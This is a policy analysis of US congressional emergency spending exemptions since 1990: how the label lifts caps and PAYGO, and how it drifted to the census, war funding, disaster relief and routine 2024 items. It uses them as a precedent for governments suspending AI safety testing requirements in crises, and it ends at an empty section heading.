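# Emergency exemptions from US budget rules as a precedent for suspending AI safety requirements in declared crises

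## What is an emergency exemption from budget rules, and why compare it with AI rules?

An emergency exemption is a provision that lets legislators or officials set a rule aside during a crisis. The United States Congress has had one for its own spending limits since 1990. Money that Congress labels an emergency requirement does not count toward those limits. Governments that write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to include a similar exemption. If a law requires developers to test an AI system before release, may a government suspend that requirement in a crisis, and will the suspension end when the crisis does?

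An AI safety requirement here means a binding duty to test, document, report on, secure or withhold an AI system because of the harm it could do. Suppose a statute requires developers to check, before releasing a large model, whether it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and to withhold the model if it does. The check takes six weeks. Then a cyberattack shuts down part of the power grid, and the government wants to use a new, unchecked model for the repairs by morning. Officials will have to improvise unless the statute names someone who can approve that.

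The budget exemption is a useful comparison because it is old and public accounts show how much has been spent under it. Research on the exemption is about spending rather than AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference from a shared structure, in which calling something an emergency lifts a general rule. The comparison is limited because a model released without testing may do harm that nobody can reverse, whereas later Congresses can try to pay down the debt that overspending adds.

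### How Congress limits its own spending

Heniff (2011), in *Emergency Designation*, distinguishes discretionary from mandatory spending by which legislation controls the money. Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriations acts, for example for the armed forces or research grants. For mandatory spending, the law that created the programme sets who qualifies for a benefit and how to calculate it, and the government pays without a yearly appropriation. In both cases the basic unit is budget authority, the legal permission for an agency to commit federal money. The cash itself, called outlays, may leave the Treasury months or years later.

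Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation, which adds money to the regular yearly appropriations. "Supplemental" and "emergency" mean different things. A supplemental without an emergency label counts against the limits like any other spending, and a regular appropriations act can contain amounts labelled as emergency spending.

Several budget limits overlap. The oldest comes from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which has the House and Senate adopt a yearly plan, called the budget resolution, that sets total spending and divides it among committees. Each chamber's appropriations committee then divides its share among its twelve subcommittees. A member who thinks a bill exceeds its share can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks a rule. The budget resolution binds only Congress. It is not a law, and the president does not sign it.

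Spending caps are statutory limits on discretionary spending for a given year. In recent decades there has usually been one cap for defence and one for everything else. If Congress appropriates more than a cap allows, the president must order sequestration, even if no member of Congress objects. Sequestration cuts every non-exempt account in the category by the same percentage to eliminate the excess.

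Mandatory spending and taxes fall under PAYGO, the pay-as-you-go rule that new benefits or tax cuts must not add to the deficit. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps two scorecards of each new law's effects, one covering five years and the other ten. If, at the end of the congressional session, either scorecard shows a net increase in the deficit for the coming budget year, sequestration follows, this time in mandatory programmes. Each chamber also has its own similar rule.

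### What the emergency label does

Congress makes an emergency designation by writing it into the bill, and no statute limits the amount it can designate. In October 2017, for instance, it appropriated $184.5 million for fighting wildfires and added that the amount was "designated by the Congress as being for an emergency requirement". *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (Lynch, 2019) reproduces the passage and lists the cap statute's requirements: the bill had to state the designation separately for each account, and the president had to agree.

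Congress may enact the labelled spending even if it would otherwise break the limit, and that spending doesn't reduce the amount available under the limit for other spending. *Budget Enforcement Rules* (Aherne 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes both effects.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Congress has a single spending cap of 100 and has passed regular bills worth 98, so 2 remain. A storm strikes, and Congress wants to spend 10 on relief.

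| | Storm bill without the label | Storm bill with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cap as enacted | 100 | 100 |
| Regular bills | 98 | 98 |
| Storm bill | 10 | 10 |
| Cap after adjustment | 100 | 110 |
| Total spending | 108 | 108 |
| Result | Breach of 8 | 2 still available |

Without the label, total spending comes to 108 and breaches the cap by 8. A member could object to the storm bill before it passes. If it passes anyway, sequestration has to remove 8. If no account is exempt, each is cut by about 7.4 per cent, so the regular programmes lose roughly 7.3 and storm relief loses roughly 0.7. Congress could avoid this cut by finding 8 in savings elsewhere, which is the kind of choice the cap is meant to force.

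With the label, OMB raises the cap by the full amount of the storm bill, to 110. Spending is still 108, and nobody has to cut anything. Congress still has the 2 that remained before the storm and can spend them on whatever it likes. Legally, the money counts under the cap, which rises to make room for it, so Lynch calls these changes "adjustments". Aherne notes that OMB raised the caps by around $193 billion for fiscal year 2021 to fit emergency designations.

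Budget resolutions often achieve the same result by having the budget committees leave the labelled amount out of the count. In the example, the committees would compare 98 with 100 and again find 2 to spare.

Suppose the regular bills come to 103 and the storm bill, with its emergency label, comes to 10. The label raises the cap from 100 to 110, but total spending is 113, so sequestration must cut 3. The relief money is exempt from that cut only if it sits in an account that would be exempt anyway. The label therefore keeps storm spending from causing a breach of the cap, but it doesn't protect aid to the storm's victims from cuts when other spending causes one.

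Now suppose the regular bills are back at 98, and appropriators move 5 of ordinary costs from them into the emergency bill. Regular spending falls to 93, emergency spending rises to 15, and the total stays at 108. No programme has gained or lost money, but the room under the cap has grown from 2 to 7, so Congress can add 5 more of ordinary spending than before. The second effect therefore makes the emergency label useful for costs unrelated to a storm, and Congress has at times used it that way.

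The mechanism works in much the same way for mandatory spending and taxes. In 2010 Congress extended unemployment benefits in an act that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares Congress's cost estimates, expected to add $33.9 billion to the deficit over the decade. Congress labelled the relevant sections an emergency, and Heniff records that none of the increase counted under the enforcement rules. For a much smaller 2021 act on help for Americans returning from abroad, OMB put the $2 million cost on the PAYGO scorecards and then subtracted it before calculating the totals. The government still spends or borrows the money, but the label changes what counts for enforcement.

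Only one of the two effects carries over neatly to AI. Suspending a required pre-release test would let a developer release a model without it, just as the emergency label lets Congress exceed a spending cap. But a testing requirement doesn't usually ration anything, so exempting one developer would leave no extra room for another. If so, the incentive to relabel ordinary business as an emergency would have a different source in AI, most obviously the time and cost of the test.

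The two also differ in how they end. A budget designation attaches to a sum of money and has no end date of its own. The 2017 wildfire money stayed available until September 2021, and it repaid accounts that the firefighting had already drained. Suspending an AI testing duty would last until somebody ended it, so when to end it would be a central question, though that question hardly arises for a single appropriation.

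### From "dire emergency" to a legal definition

Congress planned for unexpected costs within the budget long before it had a formal exemption. The 1974 act required the budget resolution to include an allowance for "contingencies" and the president's budget to include one for unanticipated, uncontrollable expenses. The president could also request supplemental money, and Congress could enact it, without any explicit limit.

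In 1985, the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act set enforceable targets for the deficit. To meet them, Congress reached budget agreements with President Ronald Reagan in 1987 and President George H. W. Bush in 1989. Both agreements capped appropriations. The emergency exemption began as an informal promise in these agreements that Congress and the president would not start supplemental spending above the caps except in a "dire emergency". Neither agreement defined the phrase, as Saturno (2007) points out in *Emergency Spending*, and neither required savings elsewhere to pay for emergency spending.

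The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 wrote the emergency exemption into law. The act used statutory caps and the first version of PAYGO to control the budgetary effects of new legislation rather than the projected deficit, which rises and falls with the economy. The caps rose by any amount designated as an emergency requirement, and PAYGO calculations excluded designated provisions. Either the president or Congress could propose a designation, but it took effect only if both agreed. Lawmakers used designations almost entirely for discretionary spending; Saturno counts only four uses on PAYGO legislation before the rules lapsed in 2002.

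The 1990 act did not define "emergency". This gave Congress and the president as much flexibility as possible, and some members soon complained that the label could cover ordinary spending. Later in the decade, a Congressional Budget Office memorandum described the exemption as a "safety valve" that both branches had thought necessary. It also reported that some lawmakers were concerned the exemption had been used mainly to evade the limits.

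A definition came from the executive branch. In June 1991 OMB, in a report that Congress had required by law, listed five conditions for deciding whether to designate spending as an emergency. The Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Emergencies* reprints them, and in substance they are these:

- **Necessary:** the expenditure is essential or vital, and more than merely useful.
- **Sudden:** the need comes into being quickly and has not built up over time.
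- **Urgent:** the need is pressing and requires action now.
- **Unforeseen:** nobody could see the need coming.
- **Not permanent:** the need is temporary.

Under the fourth condition, an emergency does not count as unforeseen if it is part of an expected total, particularly one that agencies normally estimate in advance. No one can say in January which towns a hurricane will hit in September, but the government can estimate from past years roughly what hurricanes will cost. Under the 1991 wording, the cost of an average hurricane season belongs in the regular budget, and only the excess cost of an unusual season could count as unforeseen.

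These conditions were nonbinding guidance. At the end of the decade, GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Emergency Criteria* that the federal government still had no clear criteria for emergency spending. The Senate later copied the conditions into its own rules and told committees to explain how each designation met them, but Heniff observes that no senator could object to a provision on the ground that it did not meet them.

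Congress wrote a definition of an emergency into law in the Budget Control Act of 2011, after years of resistance, mainly from its appropriations committees. The act defines an emergency as a situation that requires new money to prevent, reduce or respond to loss of life or property or a threat to national security, and that is "unanticipated", meaning sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. Four of the five conditions of 1991 survive almost unchanged. A list of purposes replaces the fifth, necessity, and "a threat to national security" is a broad item on that list. The 2011 definition also drops the sentence about expected totals. To count as unforeseen, a situation need only not have been predicted "as an emerging need", so one can still argue that a particular hurricane was unforeseen even if the hurricane season was not.

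The definition has limited legal force. Eight years after Congress enacted it, Lynch wrote that there was still no statute classifying which activities were eligible for the emergency label, which seems to conflict with the existence of a statutory definition. The most likely explanation is that the statute defines "emergency" but makes a designation depend only on formal steps, so a provision can qualify for an exemption without anyone checking whether it meets the definition.

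This kind of wording would transfer to AI rules fairly easily. The attack on the power grid in the earlier example would count as sudden and urgent. A foreign rival's steady progress in AI would not, because it builds up visibly over years, although an official might well call it a threat to national security. The budget evidence so far suggests it would be harder to enforce the test when a declared emergency fails it.

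### Which rules apply in fiscal 2026 and 2027

Statutory caps were in force for fiscal years 1991 to 2002, 2012 to 2021, and most recently 2024 and 2025, the last two under the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. (A federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.) When no caps are in force, the emergency clauses tied to them have no effect. Aherne describes how Congress has filled this gap since fiscal 2004 by writing a new exemption into budget resolutions, or into the substitute measures that a chamber adopts when there is no resolution.

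Fiscal 2026 falls in such a gap. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Status of Discretionary Appropriation Legislation* (2026) confirms that no statutory limits on discretionary spending apply to that year, but CBO still excludes emergency amounts from the total it reports for enforcement. In early February 2026, the excluded amounts came to about $66 billion of budget authority, nearly all of it from laws of earlier years such as the 2021 infrastructure act. The Senate's appropriations committee had no official allocation at that point, so there was no committee ceiling for the emergency label to lift. With no caps in force, the emergency category was, for the time being, mostly a scorekeeping convention.

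The legal basis now differs by chamber. The Senate still uses section 4001(a) of the budget resolution for fiscal 2022. The House uses section 4108 of the U.S. Congress' *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), adopted on 29 April, almost seven months into the fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026), section 4108 exempts discretionary appropriations with an emergency label by not counting them "for any purpose in the House of Representatives".

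There are no enforceable caps for fiscal 2027 either. The 2023 act only suggests that Congress limit growth in discretionary spending to 1 per cent a year through 2029, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026). A stopgap funding bill dated 2 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), shows the change of legal basis. Where the bill carries forward money that Congress had labelled under the old cap statute, it replaces that label with one based on the fiscal 2022 resolution in the Senate and on the House's own enforcement measures in the House. The Senate passed a stopgap by 90 to 6 on 8 August, but the House had already passed a different version, according to Federal Budget IQ's *House, Senate Pass Different Continuing Resolutions* (2026).

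Congress also had not finished a budget resolution for fiscal 2027 that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senate Republicans had postponed their vote until September. The Senate draft in the Congressional Record (2026) lists a section on emergency requirements that would apply only in the House. The rules for mandatory spending and taxes are more stable, because the PAYGO act of 2010 has no expiry date and contains its own emergency clause.

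The House committee's draft *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats word for word the 2011 definition, under which an emergency must be sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. Under a separate operative clause, if a bill provides discretionary money and designates the provision as an emergency requirement, the chair of the budget committee "shall not count" its effects. The draft does not require the chair to check the designation against the definition first.

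## How did the exemption spread to ordinary spending?

In the early 1990s Congress used the emergency label mainly for war, storms and earthquakes. By the end of the decade it had also used the label for farm price supports and a census, and it later added headquarters costs and law enforcement salaries. This is drift, the spread of an emergency exemption to uses that do not meet its original purpose. One way to measure drift is to check spending against the five conditions OMB wrote in 1991. An emergency cost should meet all five by being necessary, sudden, urgent, unforeseen and not permanent. The conditions were only guidance in the 1990s. Congress wrote most of them into law in 2011 but gave nobody the job of checking designations against them.

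Stricter wording alone had already fallen short once. The budget agreements of the 1980s allowed extra spending only in a "dire emergency". In testimony to a House task force, *Budgeting for Emergency Spending*, Blum (1998) repeated the joke that this rule "merely made all emergencies dire ones".

### The 1990s and the census

The Congressional Budget Office's *Emergency Spending Under the Budget Enforcement Act* (Hays and Davis, 1998) adds up the amounts labelled as emergency spending, and a memorandum of the same title (Hays and Davis, 1999) updates the totals. GAO's *Budget Enforcement Compliance Report* (2000) gives the figure for fiscal 2000. The totals, in billions of dollars of budget authority, are as follows.

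| Fiscal year | Defence | Non-defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 44.4 | 1.5 | 45.8 |
| 1992 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| 1993 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 1994 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| 1995 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| 1996 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1997 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 1998 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 1999 | 16.8 | 17.5 | 34.4 |
| 2000 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 30.8 |

Almost all of the 1991 figure was for the Gulf War, which contributions from other countries paid for in full. Excluding that war, Hays and Davis first calculated an average of about $8.9 billion a year for 1991 to 1999. In most years the bulk of the non-defence money went to disaster relief.

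Congress designated a few routine costs as emergencies from early on. Every year from fiscal 1992, it gave that label to help with poor households' heating bills in its regular appropriations, even though cold winters are neither unforeseen nor temporary. The sums were small. Before fiscal 1999, the health department, which runs the programme, never received more than $665 million of emergency money in a year's regular appropriations bills.

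In October 1998, Congress passed an omnibus act that combined eight regular appropriations bills with $21.4 billion of emergency money. Regular bills had never before carried more than about $2.1 billion of it in a year. Some of the money was for sudden events, such as crop losses from droughts and floods. But Hays and Davis also list costs that received the emergency label for the first time, including $1 billion for missile defence, $200 million for shortfalls and other needs in the military health programme, and work to prepare government computers for the year 2000. The year 2000 problem had a known date, although its cost was hard to predict.

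Farm price supports also received the emergency label for the first time. In the act, Congress justified them as compensation for "loss of markets in 1998 due to circumstances beyond their control". A fall in crop prices can be urgent for a farmer, but it is a recurring risk, so the aid fits poorly with the condition that a need be unforeseen. Two weeks before he signed the omnibus act, President Bill Clinton vetoed a farm bill because he considered its emergency aid inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Using Supplemental Spending Bills to Raid the Budget Surplus*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, questioned whether the price supports were an emergency. It also argued that a separate emergency bill was redundant if its contents could be passed with eight regular bills.

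Seven months later Congress passed a supplemental appropriation with nearly $15 billion of emergency money, mainly for military operations in Kosovo and Southwest Asia and for disaster relief. It included about $1.8 billion for military pay and retirement in the following fiscal year, although pay is among an army's most predictable costs. Representative Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat, later complained in the House that billions of dollars of that spring's emergency spending had nothing to do with Kosovo.

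Together the two acts account for nearly all of the $34.4 billion in fiscal 1999. The number of government accounts with emergency money rose from 60 in fiscal 1998 to 214 a year later, according to Hays and Davis. Congress also paid for less of the emergency money with savings elsewhere. The 1998 supplemental included $2.6 billion of cuts alongside $5.4 billion of emergency money, and the 1999 supplemental included about $2 billion of cuts alongside nearly $15 billion.

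One could still defend the decade's emergency spending as a whole. Hays and Davis report the view that disasters had been unusually frequent, with Hurricane Andrew and the Los Angeles riots in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994. They thought it was largely subjective whether a given cost was a true emergency, and they could not tell whether fiscal 1999 was an exception or the start of a trend. They noted that the caps would tighten sharply from fiscal 2000, which would add to the pressure to label spending as an emergency.

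For fiscal 2000, Congress labelled $4,476 million for the census an emergency, though the Constitution requires a census every ten years. Bill Young, the Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, explained in a debate on 4 August 1999 that the negotiators of the 1997 balanced budget agreement had set aside no money for the census, and neither had that year's budget resolution.

Members of both parties objected. David Obey, the senior Democrat on Young's committee, warned in the Congressional Record that if the census qualified, "any item in the appropriation bills is fair game". He added that abuse of the label would make it harder for Congress to use its emergency powers in a real disaster. Doggett noted that the country had faced the same "emergency" every ten years since 1790. According to CCMC's census newsletter, Republican Senator Judd Gregg asked a witness, "Is the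 census in 2000 an emergency?"

The emergency label was easier to justify for part of the money. The Census Bureau had planned to supplement its count with statistical sampling, but in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not do so for the figures that apportion seats in the House. The bureau then asked for more than $1.7 billion extra, according to GAO's *2000 Census*. The late change was arguably sudden but not wholly unforeseen, since the bureau had estimated in August 1997 that a census without sampling could cost up to $800 million more. CCMC's *Congress Clears Spending Bills for 2000* confirms that the final bill applied the label to all of the census money, including some $2.8 billion unrelated to the ruling.

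The emergency label on the census money survived partly because removing it would have meant finding cuts elsewhere. Government Executive's *Emergency funding likely to survive in House* (1999) describes a plan by two Republicans, Tom Coburn and Mark Sanford, to offer an amendment that would strike the label and send the bill back for savings. Their colleague Michael Castle complained that Congress was getting "freer and freer with what we call an emergency", but he would not offer such an amendment himself because he could not see where to cut $4.5 billion from a $35.8 billion bill. John Sununu, another Republican, argued that the census was an emergency because its cost had risen and the 1997 agreement had not included it. On that reasoning, Congress could create an emergency by leaving a known cost out of its plan.

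Besides the census, that year's total included $7.2 billion for defence operations and maintenance and $1.7 billion for children's and family services, according to GAO. OMB's final report for fiscal 2000 raised the caps on budget authority by $31.8 billion, and all but about $2 billion of the increase was for emergencies.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were sudden and unforeseen, so the first money for the war in Afghanistan plainly qualified as emergency spending. The later money is harder to justify. *The $15 Trillion Emergency Spending Loophole* (2025), by Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts it with funding for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, where Congress used supplementals at the start of the fighting and then usually moved the costs into the regular defence budget. After 2001, the extra money continued for two decades.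 By the end of fiscal 2016, Congress had given the Defense Department $1.6 trillion for war-related activities, largely through supplementals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding* (2017). Lett calculates that money outside the regular defence budget averaged 18 per cent of the department's total from fiscal 2001 to 2023.

The usual justification is that nobody can say in advance how long a military operation will last or what it will cost. Hays and Davis had recorded the same reasoning for peacekeeping in Bosnia, which received emergency money in fiscal 1997 and again in fiscal 1999. The argument is sound when a government suddenly sends more troops, but weaker when forces have been in a country for five years, because most of their costs for the coming year are known. By that stage the spending no longer met the conditions "sudden" and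 "unforeseen", and after a decade it was hard to call temporary.

Congress responded by giving war spending its own label. The first Iraq and Afghanistan supplementals used the ordinary emergency designation. In the budget resolution for fiscal 2005, the House created a separate exemption for contingency operations in the "global war on terrorism", and both chambers used versions of it in most of the following years. Aherne notes that these versions often had a ceiling, such as $70 billion for fiscal 2009. The Budget Control Act of 2011 then added the category, Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO), to the cap statute with no ceiling.

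The law did not define which activities qualified for OCO money, and the formal steps were the same as for emergencies. From fiscal 2012 to 2018, OCO accounted for about $646 billion of the $891 billion that Congress spent outside the caps, or 73 per cent, according to Lynch. The yearly amount fell from $126.5 billion in 2012 to about $74 billion in 2015 and 2016, then rose to $104 billion in 2017, of which $21 billion was not defence spending.

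The emergency label covered about $0.2 billion in fiscal 2014 and $1.7 billion in fiscal 2016. War spending had moved to another exemption, so counting only emergency spending would give a false impression of restraint. A measure of drift has to include every exemption from the caps.

In 2010, OMB and the Defense Department issued written criteria for OCO to separate war costs from the regular, or "base", budget. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2017) found them outdated. They did not cover the full scope of the department's request for fiscal 2017, and they omitted places such as Syria and Libya where it had begun operations. GAO recommended that OMB and the department revise them. Part of the problem was therefore that officials kept using criteria written for the wars of 2010 as the fighting moved.

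OCO also paid for costs unrelated to war. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2018) found that the department committed $9.1 billion of OCO operation and maintenance money to base requirements, such as headquarters, maintenance and transport. GAO defines base requirements as the continuing costs of routine operations, which the department would have with or without a war. These costs fail the same conditions as the census. Congress expressly allowed this use in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016, and the amount was roughly 15 per cent of that year's OCO money for defence.

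Critics called the account a "slush fund". Inside Defense reported in January 2017 that they included the nominee to head OMB, the office that helps decide what belongs in the account. Lett quotes GAO's complaint that the weak criteria "hindered" officials "in their ability to set priorities and make funding trade-offs".

The Biden administration discontinued the OCO account in 2021. The caps of the 2011 act expired after fiscal 2021, so an exemption from them no longer had any use. The account's end is therefore weak evidence that Congress can give up such a category while it is still useful. The legal basis for the OCO label also remained, and Aherne notes that Congress could have used the label under the caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

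### The Disaster Relief Fund

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Disaster Relief Fund, the main source of money for general federal disaster relief. Supplemental appropriations provided about 70 per cent of the fund's money between 1964 and 2020, according to a Congressional Research Service figure that the Cato Institute cites.

That percentage includes supplementals without an emergency label. A supplemental need not carry one, and the formal label did not exist for the first 26 years of the period. A high share of supplementals also does not by itself show bad planning, because disaster costs are very uneven. Even a fund with enough money for a normal year would need a large top-up after the worst hurricanes.

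The stronger evidence is that FEMA received emergency money every year from fiscal 1992 to 1999. The smallest amount was $1.6 billion and the average was about $2.9 billion, according to figures in Hays and Davis. Nobody could have predicted the specific floods, but after a few years it was safe to assume that FEMA would need at least $1.6 billion extra each year. By OMB's 1991 test, at least this minimum belonged in the regular budget.

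Blum explained that presidents usually requested, and Congress usually provided, less than disaster accounts might need, to keep total appropriations under the caps. When a disaster came, a supplemental appropriation made up the difference outside the caps. The estimates of need could also be too low, because administrations left very costly events, such as Hurricane Hugo and the Northridge earthquake, out of the historical average for disaster relief. Those events seemed exceptional at the time.

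The government could forecast emergency spending when it chose to. In his budget for fiscal 1998, Clinton proposed a $5.8 billion reserve for domestic emergencies, based on the average since 1991. The reserve would have shown the cost in advance, but because he wanted it kept outside the caps, it would not have competed with other spending.

According to Hays and Davis, defenders of the existing practice mainly feared that tighter planning would leave real emergencies short of money, and wanted Congress to judge each request on its merits instead of handing the president a standing fund. Critics answered that generous aid after an emergency discourages people from buying insurance and reducing risks beforehand. Lett similarly argues that states have less reason to prepare when the federal government pays most of the costs.

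In 2011 Congress gave disaster relief its own exemption from the caps, this time with a limit. Each year's maximum was the average of the previous ten years' funding, excluding the highest and lowest years, plus some unused room from the year before. Aherne credits the change with moving more disaster money into the annual spending bills and somewhat reducing the demand for supplementals.

The limit did not restrain total spending after a year of severe hurricanes. The formula had lowered it from $18.43 billion in 2015 to $7.366 billion by fiscal 2018, and Congress appropriated exactly that amount in the regular bill. But after Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, Congress also gave the fund $23.5 billion under the emergency label, which had no limit. It changed the formula in the same year, and OMB put the new limit for fiscal 2019 at nearly $15 billion. The three hurricanes were a real emergency,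 so this was a proper use of the label. But it also shows that a limit on one exemption restrains spending only as long as Congress chooses not to use another.

### Emergency labels under the 2023 caps

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 restored spending caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and kept the emergency exemption. The Congressional Budget Office projected that the act would reduce deficits by $182 billion from fiscal 2023 to 2025, mainly through the caps. Over the same years, according to the Cato Institute, Congress passed two supplemental spending bills that provided $206 billion for disaster relief and for aid to Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific region. Congress also designated more than $138 billion in its annual spending bills as emergency spending. Together, the two amounts total at least $344 billion, nearly twice the projected saving.

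Lett concludes that emergency spending erased the saving and more, but the comparison is rough. The $182 billion is a projected reduction in deficits over three years, and the government can take longer than that to spend appropriations. Congress might also have passed much of the foreign aid and disaster relief whatever the caps allowed. The $138 billion in the annual bills is more telling, because Congress is supposed to use those bills to make ordinary choices within a limit. That amount alone equals about three quarters of the projected saving.

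Lett describes the labelled money in the annual bills as mainly for routine operations. His examples from 2024 include:

- $8 billion for rental assistance
- $450 million for space exploration at NASA
- $328 million for salaries and expenses at the Drug Enforcement Administration
- $250 million more for holding federal prisoners
- $163 million for salaries and expenses at the Marshals Service, which protects federal courts
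- $50 million for operations at the International Trade Administration

His full list comes to about $9.9 billion, most of it the rental assistance. The list shows that Congress labelled routine costs as emergencies, but it is too short to establish how much of the $138 billion was routine.

Most of these programmes are arguably necessary, but they fail the other conditions, since salaries and prisons are permanent costs that an agency knows of a year in advance. Reason's *Congress Wastes Billions With Bogus Emergency Declaration* adds the Democratic and Republican national conventions of 2024, which take place every four years. Congress justified the two supplementals by citing war abroad and disasters at home. It did not have to justify the routine items, because the cap statute did not require an explanation of how a cost met the definition of an emergency.

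In the same article, David Ditch of the Heritage Foundation objected that Congress had turned an escape valve into "a major source of funding for federal activity". The Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation both favour a smaller government and would oppose some of these programmes however they were labelled. But their objection to the emergency label doesn't depend on that view, because someone who wants more rental assistance can still ask why it should not count under the cap.

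### Four mechanisms of drift

Four mechanisms produced these cases. In one, Congress adds unrelated items to an urgent bill, as it did with military pay in the Kosovo supplemental. According to the Cato Institute, the 2013 Hurricane Sandy relief bill also contained money for salmon fisheries in Alaska and for expanding a train service in New York. The emergency is real and few members want to vote against relief for its victims, so the unrelated items pass too. Catching them requires checking each item, because the bill as a whole does respond to an emergency.

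Underfunding begins earlier, when Congress writes a regular budget that provides too little for a cost it can foresee. The shortfall later becomes the reason for emergency money. This happened with the Disaster Relief Fund over decades, and with the census in a single year because the 1997 agreement left the count out altogether. The routine labels of 2024 seem to be a faster version, in which one annual bill gives an agency both its regular amount and an emergency top-up for the same kind of work.

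Underfunding frees room under the budget cap, but a duty to test AI models has no cap to create that incentive. By inference, though, something similar could happen if a government hired too few people to carry out or review the tests. Delays would then be predictable, and officials could cite them in each crisis as a reason to suspend the duty.

War spending is the main example of an exemption being renewed after the spending was no longer a surprise. The first supplementals met the conditions, but later ones increasingly did not, and no single year marked the change. Each request resembled the one before it, and moving the costs into the regular budget would have forced cuts elsewhere. Spending on Bosnia had followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Renewal is probably the mechanism that applies most directly to AI, because it doesn't depend on a spending cap. If a government suspended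 testing so that engineers could use a new model to repair the power grid, they would come to rely on that model. Restoring the testing requirement a month later might mean switching the model off until it passed.

Finally, Congress can turn a former exception into a new permanent category. It did this for war with OCO and for disaster relief with the 2011 adjustment. It later did the same for firefighting, which had received emergency money in regular appropriations bills in nearly every year from fiscal 1993 to 1999. In 2018, Congress created a separate wildfire exemption for fiscal 2020 to 2027.

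These categories differ in design. OCO had no definition and no ceiling, and it absorbed headquarters costs. The wildfire exemption has an annual maximum, starting at $2.25 billion, and applies only to spending above $1.394 billion, the average firefighting cost reported in the president's budget request for fiscal 2015. Predictable firefighting costs therefore have to fit under the regular spending cap. A comparable risk for AI would be a standing exemption for models that an agency describes as important to national security. Nobody would need to declare an emergency to use it, so limits on emergency declarations would not apply to those models.

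## How much of the exempted spending answered a real emergency?

Probably more than half of the exempted spending answered a real emergency. Most of the money Congress exempted from its budget limits between 1991 and 2025 followed two widely recognised crises, the recession that began in December 2007 and the Covid-19 pandemic. Routine costs such as the census and agency salaries seem to be a small part of the total. War spending is the only large category whose status as an emergency is doubtful.

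### What the Cato estimate counts

No government office publishes a running total of emergency spending. The fullest estimate is in *The $15 Trillion Emergency Spending Loophole* (Lett, 2025). Lett works for the Cato Institute, which favours lower federal spending. He calculates that Congress designated $12.5 trillion as emergency spending from 1991 to 2025, in 2025 dollars, or $9.6 trillion before adjusting for inflation. Interest adds $2.5 trillion, bringing the adjusted total to the $15 trillion in the title.

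The count includes emergency money in regular and supplemental appropriations acts, increases in mandatory spending that Congress exempted from PAYGO, war spending under the OCO label, and spending under the separate exemptions for disasters and wildfires. Lett left out laws that were not clearly a response to an emergency from the start.

Much of the total consists of forecasts. Public data on what agencies spent are scarce, so for individual laws Lett preferred ten-year estimates of budget authority. These estimates include a law's whole expected cost, even if agencies later spend less. He thinks the true cost could be significantly higher than his total, but for some programmes it could be lower.

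To calculate interest, he assumed that the government borrowed every dollar except in the four surplus years from 1998 to 2001, and paid the average rate on Treasury securities. This is mostly reasonable because exempt funds still add to the deficit, as the congressional scholar Don Wolfensberger points out in *A Debate Worth Having on Emergency Offsets*. But the assumption appears to treat the 1991 Gulf War money as borrowed, although other countries paid for it. The interest figure also doesn't measure the cost of the exemption itself, because Congress might have borrowed for much of the same relief under stricter rules.

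The paper gives inconsistent figures for this spending's share of all budget authority: 9 per cent in its summary, 8 per cent in its main text, and a historical average of 5.7 per cent in a chart. An earlier edition, *Curbing Federal Emergency Spending* (Boccia and Lett, 2024), used 8 per cent throughout, so the main text's figure may be left over from it. The 5.7 per cent is probably a simple average of the yearly percentages, which gives a quiet year as much weight as a crisis year. Those percentages varied from 3 per cent in 1991 to 17.7 per cent in 2009 and 31.7 per cent in 2020.

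Part of the total was also not strictly "designated" as emergency spending. One of the largest laws in the count is the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief act of March 2021, which increased mandatory outlays by about $1.8 trillion according to CBO's *The Budgetary Effects of Major Laws* (2021). Congress passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that every provision in a reconciliation bill must change spending or revenue. A clause exempting the act from PAYGO would therefore have needed 60 votes to survive an objection.

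Eight days after the American Rescue Plan became law, the House took up a separate bill to keep it off the PAYGO scorecards (Congressional Record, 2021). The attempt evidently failed, because the act is not among the laws excluded through 2025 that are listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). American Action Forum's *Congress Broke PAYGO* attributes a $742 billion balance on the scorecard largely to the act. Lett's total before inflation would be nearly a fifth smaller without the American Rescue Plan.

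The same list shows that the emergency label alone kept about $2.04 trillion in mandatory spending and tax changes off the ten-year scorecard from 2010 to 2025, nearly three quarters of it in 2020. Congress kept a further $7.8 trillion off by writing exemptions into individual laws without using the emergency label. About half of that came from the American Taxpayer Relief Act, and Lett's total includes that act's spending but not its tax cuts. His total is therefore better understood as crisis-related spending that was exempt from the usual limits, whether or not it was formally labeled an emergency.

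### Where the money went

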